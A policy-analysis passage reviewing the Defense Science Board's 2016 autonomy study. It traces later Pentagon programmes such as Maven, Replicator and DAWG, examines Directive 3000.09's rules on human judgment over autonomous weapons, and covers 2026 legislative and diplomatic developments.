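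The goal was a better than 90 percent chance that the transmitted data would include the information about a target. If the enemy has 20 missile launchers and the software includes each one with an independent probability of 0.9, the chance that it includes all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, and on average it leaves out two. An analyst on the ground could not find the missing launchers, because the raw images would still be on the aircraft. The board wanted the data kept for retraining, which would help on later flights.

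The mine clearance project had a simpler goal. The Navy used one undersea vehicle to search for mines, waited for people to examine its sonar data, and then sent a different vehicle to destroy what they had found. An operator steered the second vehicle through a wire from a crewed ship inside the minefield. The project would give the search vehicle software that recognised mines and asked a remote operator to confirm each one. It would also let the disposal vehicle find the mine again by itself, so that the operator could control the destruction from outside the minefield. An unmanned boat or large unmanned undersea vehicle would carry both vehicles, reducing two trips to one.

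This is one of the better designed projects because it keeps a human in the loop and builds on existing vehicles and research that the Office of Naval Research had already begun. Sailors would work with the developers throughout, and the Navy's 5th Fleet would receive the system after four years, though the cost estimate covers only three. The main difficulty is communication, because each human confirmation requires a working link and radio travels poorly through seawater. Human confirmation also does not catch mines that the software fails to detect.

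### The stretch problems

The board modeled the stretch problems partly on DARPA's Grand Challenges, the prize races that spurred work on self-driving cars. It wanted "hard-but-not-too-hard" goals, repeated contests, and a mix of companies, universities, operators, testers and policymakers.

- A DARPA contest, at about $75 million over four years, would develop software to identify what causes social movements and forecast where they might lead.
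- The Army would hold annual "swarm games", at $25 million a year, in which hundreds or thousands of cheap machines attack or defend a target.
- DARPA would spend $80 million over five years on detecting large-scale intrusions into internet-connected devices.
- Another $60 million over six years would go to military vehicles that can recover from cyber attacks on their own.
- The Air Force Research Laboratory would aim to produce a new air attack plan within an hour, at $25 million a year.

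Both cyber contests would pay defenders ten times as much as attackers, because defence is harder. The swarm games are also well thought out. Most Pentagon research was on swarms of sophisticated machines that communicate constantly, while the board was interested in swarms more like fire ants, which follow a few simple rules and can build a raft from their own bodies. Such a swarm would have few communications to jam, but its behaviour would be hard to predict.

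The contest on social movements has the weakest design. Forecasts of current events can't be checked against known outcomes, so one prize would go to the system with the most persuasive account of the events' causes. Entrants would first have to predict past events correctly, but a plausible and wrong explanation could still win, which would encourage the over-trust the board had warned about.

### What followed

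The study's influence is easiest to trace in speeches, such as Robert Work's remarks in 2015, and in a later Navy study that used its terms. The evidence linking the Defense Science Board study to later programmes is mostly that they resemble what it recommended.

Indirect evidence suggests that the Pentagon did not set up the recommended executive committee. Hicks and Sherman describe the Innovation Steering Group, which the Pentagon created in March 2021, as the first department-wide body of four-star rank devoted to advising on science and technology. They might not have counted a committee confined to autonomy, but it seems unlikely that one of the rank the board wanted had been running since 2016. Hicks's team also ran a programme of early experiments, much like those in Recommendation 6, that tested 23 projects in the field. Nine were mature enough to pass to the services.

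Project Maven is the most likely case of direct influence. Robert Work set it up in April 2017 to use machine learning to find objects in drone video, a job the board had complained analysts were doing by hand. He knew the study well, but his founding memo cites only "numerous studies" without naming it. Maven's early software also ran on the ground, whereas the board had wanted it on the aircraft. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its Maven contract after thousands of employees protested. This exposed a gap in the premise of relying on commercial technology, since a company able to build what the Pentagon wants may still refuse to.

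The board followed up on Recommendation 11 with a task force on counter-autonomy and released a summary of the task force's findings in 2020. This work shows continuity in the board's advice, but it is not evidence that the Pentagon had acted on it.

The Navy's Orca, an extra-large undersea vehicle built by Boeing, resembles the large UUVs the board had imagined carrying payloads to distant waters, but the Navy traced it to an urgent request from military commanders. GAO found that by 2022 the Orca was at least three years late and $242 million, or 64 percent, over its original estimate.

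Replicator came closest to a full trial of faster adoption. Hicks announced it in August 2023 to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. Senior leaders backed it, and it drew on commercial suppliers. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 75 percent of the more than 30 companies with contracts were not traditional defence contractors. Hicks and Sherman attribute the initiative to China's military growth and lessons from earlier reforms, so here too the link to the study is a resemblance to what it recommended.

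The Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). That would be less than half the target of 2,000, but the exact number is classified, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract. Contracts help build an industry, but the target was for systems in the hands of troops. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had testified that June to "enormous strides", a claim Responsible Statecraft contrasted with the delivery figures.

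The shortfall supports the board's view that the Pentagon is slow, and suggests that senior leaders' attention is not enough to fix that. The number of drones is also a poor measure of autonomy. Ukraine's use of as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month inspired Replicator, but it mainly showed the value of using drones in large numbers. The Congressional Research Service judged that swarms that coordinate themselves would probably need further advances in AI or communications.

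In August 2025 Hegseth moved Replicator's second phase, which dealt with defence against small drones, to a new task force. The task force does part of what Recommendation 11 called for, though it covers small drones whether or not they are autonomous. The rest of Replicator went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. According to an opinion article in Defense One (2026), Replicator struggled partly because it lacked a permanent home and steady funding, which the board's executive committee was supposed to secure for such projects.

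Policy in 2026 has emphasized speed much more. The 30-day deadline in the January AI strategy resembles the board's emphasis on time to fielding, but the strategy's testing waivers go against the board's advice. In April the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for DAWG in fiscal 2027 (DefenseScoop, 2026), about 240 times the $225.9 million DAWG received in 2026. Including counter-drone technology, the request totaled $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Hegseth also announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

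Much of the increase may come from a change in accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all the department's unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, so some of the money would have appeared elsewhere in earlier budgets. Even so, the board's ten demonstrations together would have cost about 2 percent of that one-year request.

DAWG is also closer to the central office that the board decided against than to the committee it recommended. An office with its own budget may well deliver drones faster than Replicator did. But the services will still have to train people to use the drones and pay to replace them, and the board had warned that such offices tended to fail when they handed their work over to the services.

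## Human judgment over the use of force

The Pentagon's autonomous weapons have to comply with Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. The directive requires designers to allow for human judgment over the use of force, and senior officials to approve some kinds of weapon before the services develop and field them. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

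### What the directive requires

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This includes a missile that homes in on a chosen ship without further guidance.
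- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one that lets an operator stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how narrowly the operator chooses its targets. An operator who sends a weapon against a particular flotilla has selected a specific target group, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. A type of vessel is not specific enough, so if the operator tells the weapon to attack any frigate it meets, the weapon selects the targets and is autonomous.

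The directive requires that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and neither version uses the phrase "human in the loop". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats the idea that the directive requires a human in the loop as a myth. A commander can exercise judgment by activating a weapon in a certain place for a certain time. The weapon must then finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for more input.

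Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets. Four kinds of system are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, meaning attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers, provided they target equipment rather than people;
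- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by targeting equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or anything that is not a weapon system.

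Early critics disagreed about whether these rules amounted to a ban. Human Rights Watch (2013) read the 2012 text as a temporary ban on lethal force by fully autonomous systems, because it listed only non-lethal uses for them. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Gubrud (2012) saw at first glance a "stony rejection" of calls for a ban. The text supports Gubrud's reading, because another paragraph lets senior officials approve uses outside the list.

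There is little public evidence of how strict the review is. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a 2019 Congressional Research Service report identified no weapon that had gone through it, and in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. The review may have deterred developers, or their weapons may all have qualified for an exemption.

### What changed in 2023 and 2026

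The 2023 revision clarified the process more than it tightened the rules. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits on development. Lawfare also judged it close to the original in substance.

The 2023 revision also made some smaller changes to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, which matters more as the Pentagon buys more of those vehicles. It dropped a rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform could not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. Part of that protection survives, because a weapon with a mode in which it is meant to choose targets no longer qualifies for the semi-autonomous exemption. The revision also omits the 2012 condition that a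 waiver could not remove the legal review, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the directive may have changed again.

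### Where the study misread the directive

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study correctly stated the 2012 directive's main point, that it did not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons but required a much more rigorous review of them.

The study makes an important mistake in describing human-supervised systems, the 2012 name for operator-supervised ones. It says that a person can intervene and stop an engagement, "with the exception of time-critical attacks on platforms or installations". Under the directive, defence against such attacks is a use that does not need senior review, but the operator must still be able to intervene, because that ability is part of the definition of a supervised system. The only exception in the clause on senior review concerned people, whom the system could not select as targets.

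Designers of an air-defence system must give operators a way to stop it when it is in automatic mode, even though an operator may be too slow to do so. The study gives the misleading impression that the Pentagon had given up human control in the fastest engagements.

The board also imprecisely equated semi-autonomous weapons with having a human in the loop. Under the directive, an operator can choose a group of targets and fire a homing missile without confirming anything afterwards. The board's summary also left out the list of exclusions, including the one for mines, although the board went on to propose a minefield.

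### Two definitions of autonomy

The study defined autonomy broadly, as a system's ability to compose and choose among courses of action. The directive's narrower test is only whether a weapon selects and engages targets after someone activates it. A system can therefore count as autonomous under one definition but not the other.

| System | Study's definition | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence that fires by a fixed rule while an operator watches | Automated | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon |
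| Missile that homes in on a ship an operator chose | Depends on its software | Semi-autonomous weapon |
| Standalone software that drafts a plan of air attacks | Autonomous, at rest | Probably outside its scope |
| Software that chooses how to block a cyber attack | Autonomous, at rest | Outside its scope |

The directive's test is better for controlling force because it covers dangerous fixed-rule weapons that the study would classify as automated rather than autonomous. But the test is broad, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual select-and-engage definition includes mundane systems that have existed for decades.

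The test also does not cover software that shapes an attack before anyone activates a weapon. When US Central Command used Claude to help prioritise about 1,000 targets in Iran, the weapons could still be classed as semi-autonomous as long as people selected the targets, however little time they spent on each. CSIS therefore proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would bring such software under the directive, but could also subject much ordinary intelligence software to weapons rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead.

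The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, added to the confusion over terms. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, as The Next Web reported that October. In an interview in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz called Anthropic's position reasonable but criticised its phrase "fully autonomous weapons", because "nobody knows what they mean".

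### An autonomous minefield

Recommendation 18 is a hard case for the directive. The Defense Science Board asked the Navy and DARPA to spend $60 million over three years on an experiment with "a minefield of autonomous lethal UUVs". A large unmanned undersea vehicle (UUV) would carry smaller armed ones to an area and release them. The smaller vehicles would wait or search, and attack ships that their software recognised as targets. The experiment itself would use simulated charges.

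People would exercise judgment at several points, all before an attack. Analysts would decide which ships the software should treat as targets. A commander would choose the area, using intelligence about who sails there. Someone would then activate the minefield by message, before or after the large vehicle released the mines. From then on, the software would choose each ship to attack. The large vehicle might relay some commands, but the board recognised that secrecy could severely limit communication.

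Whoever activates the minefield therefore approves attacks on ships they have not seen, based on a forecast of traffic. The share of attacks that are mistakes depends heavily on that traffic. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software recognises 95 percent of enemy warships and mistakes 1 percent of other ships for warships. If 10 warships and 990 other ships pass, the mines will on average attack 9.5 warships and 9.9 other ships, so more than half of the attacks will be mistakes. If a public warning cuts the other traffic to 90 ships, the expected number of mistakes falls to 0.9, or about 9 percent of attacks.

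A commander who knows the traffic can therefore prevent more mistakes than a modest software improvement would. But that knowledge goes out of date while the mines are in place, and a public warning would reveal a secret minefield. The board did not specify how long the mines would stay active or whether a commander could switch them off, such as after a ceasefire. Elsewhere it quoted the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* on munitions that deactivate themselves to reduce the risk to civilians, but it did not ask for this feature in the minefield.

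It is also unclear whether the directive would apply to these UUVs, because both versions exclude mines without defining them. If the UUVs are mines, the directive requires neither senior review nor "appropriate levels" of judgment, although the law of war still applies. If they are autonomous weapons, they would need approval before development and again before fielding, because they would fit none of the exemptions.

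The directive is better read as covering them. It expressly applies to guided munitions that can select targets automatically, and a vehicle that searches for ships and moves to attack them fits that description. If calling such a weapon a mine excluded it, developers could avoid the directive by choosing a different name. But the wording also allows the opposite reading, and the Pentagon would be interpreting its own rule. In either case, the experiment could probably go ahead without senior review, because the review comes before formal development and fielding, and the 2023 text does not count experiments as fielding.

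### The drone squadron

The board was more cautious about the drones it proposed for small ground units. A squadron of 10 to 40 drones would organise itself, take objectives from soldiers through a handheld app or an earpiece, and keep working when the enemy jammed its communications. They would need a communications link "only when lethal force is a factor".

A jammed squadron could still carry out surveillance, but it could not strike. This restriction fits the 2012 rule on lost communications, but it would let an enemy with a good jammer prevent strikes. A live link would also not guarantee careful judgment. The board did not specify who would approve a strike or what that person would see, and the soldiers using the drones would not have to monitor them. It also did not explain why a strike on land needed a live link when the mines could attack without one.

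### Rivals with looser rules

Robert Work's public position was narrower than the directive, which already allowed officials to approve lethal autonomous weapons. At a Washington Post event in March 2016, he said that the Pentagon would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, except for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He also said that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. His position was therefore a statement of intent that could change in response to a rival.

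The Defense Science Board also expected many potential adversaries to have less restrictive policies, especially on lethal autonomy, and asked how the United States could compensate. The worry is that a weapon that must wait for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't, or may be useless once the enemy jams its communications link.

There are good objections to loosening the rules for this reason. The board cited no evidence about rivals' actual policies when it made the prediction. Looser rules may also be a disadvantage, because weapons that select the wrong targets can waste ammunition and hit friendly forces. The directive already gives the Pentagon a lot of freedom where speed matters most. Supervised defences against sudden attacks do not need senior review, and officials can approve other autonomous weapons or waive the review in an emergency. The argument is strongest for attacks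 in heavily jammed areas, but there it supports using the approval process, not abolishing it. The board did not recommend changing the directive, and its main answer to adversaries' autonomous systems was to learn how to defeat them.

### Better communication or stricter rules

The board treated public concern mainly as a communication problem, since most military uses of autonomy are not lethal. Recommendation 10 would require every autonomous programme to have a communications plan explaining the programme's safeguards, such as security measures and audit trails. Officials would also engage the public regularly to build confidence that the Pentagon was following treaties and its own policies.

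Openness would do much more for people who think the Pentagon has no rules than for critics who have read the rules and object to what they allow. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued that the directive could make it easier to develop autonomous weapons and noted that the United States was among the countries resisting negotiations on a binding treaty.

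For public engagement, the board recommended learning from the Army's programmes for destroying chemical weapons. Many people living near the stockpiles opposed burning the weapons, and one of the programmes existed to develop alternatives. In that case, public objections changed what the government did as well as how it explained itself.

A total ban would have to deal with defensive systems that protect crews from incoming missiles. Some critics have instead proposed a stricter standard of control. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, calls for a legal minimum decision window for autonomous lethal engagement. This would add a measurable element to the directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgment, which has none. But a fixed window could make missile defence impossible unless the law exempted it, and a person can still spend the required time looking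 at a misleading screen.

### Law and diplomacy in 2026

Congress has considered writing the directive's main requirements into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". To support that judgment, the draft requires that operators be able to supervise the system, intervene or end its actions, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system must record the data and logic it used to select targets.

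The draft would write the directive's review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses. It would ban using autonomy or AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not using AI to choose nuclear targets. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee also wanted more autonomous weapons.

These rules would be stricter than the directive about supervision. The directive requires clear procedures for switching off the functions of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, but it allows autonomous weapons that no operator supervises once they are active. The Senate draft would require every system it covers to allow for supervision. If its rules applied to Recommendation 18, a minefield that nobody could contact would violate them. The rules would be harder to enforce because the draft gives an important testing role to DOT&E,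 whose staff Hegseth had cut.

Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version of the bill on 4 June. In early December Congress was still deciding what the final bill would contain, according to The Washington Sun, so the Senate committee's rules were not yet law.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that China had said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent's version is broader than the directive, since it would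 cover planning software as well as weapons. But without a written text, it is unclear whether being "involved" requires a human to approve each strike or whether activating a minefield and leaving would be enough.
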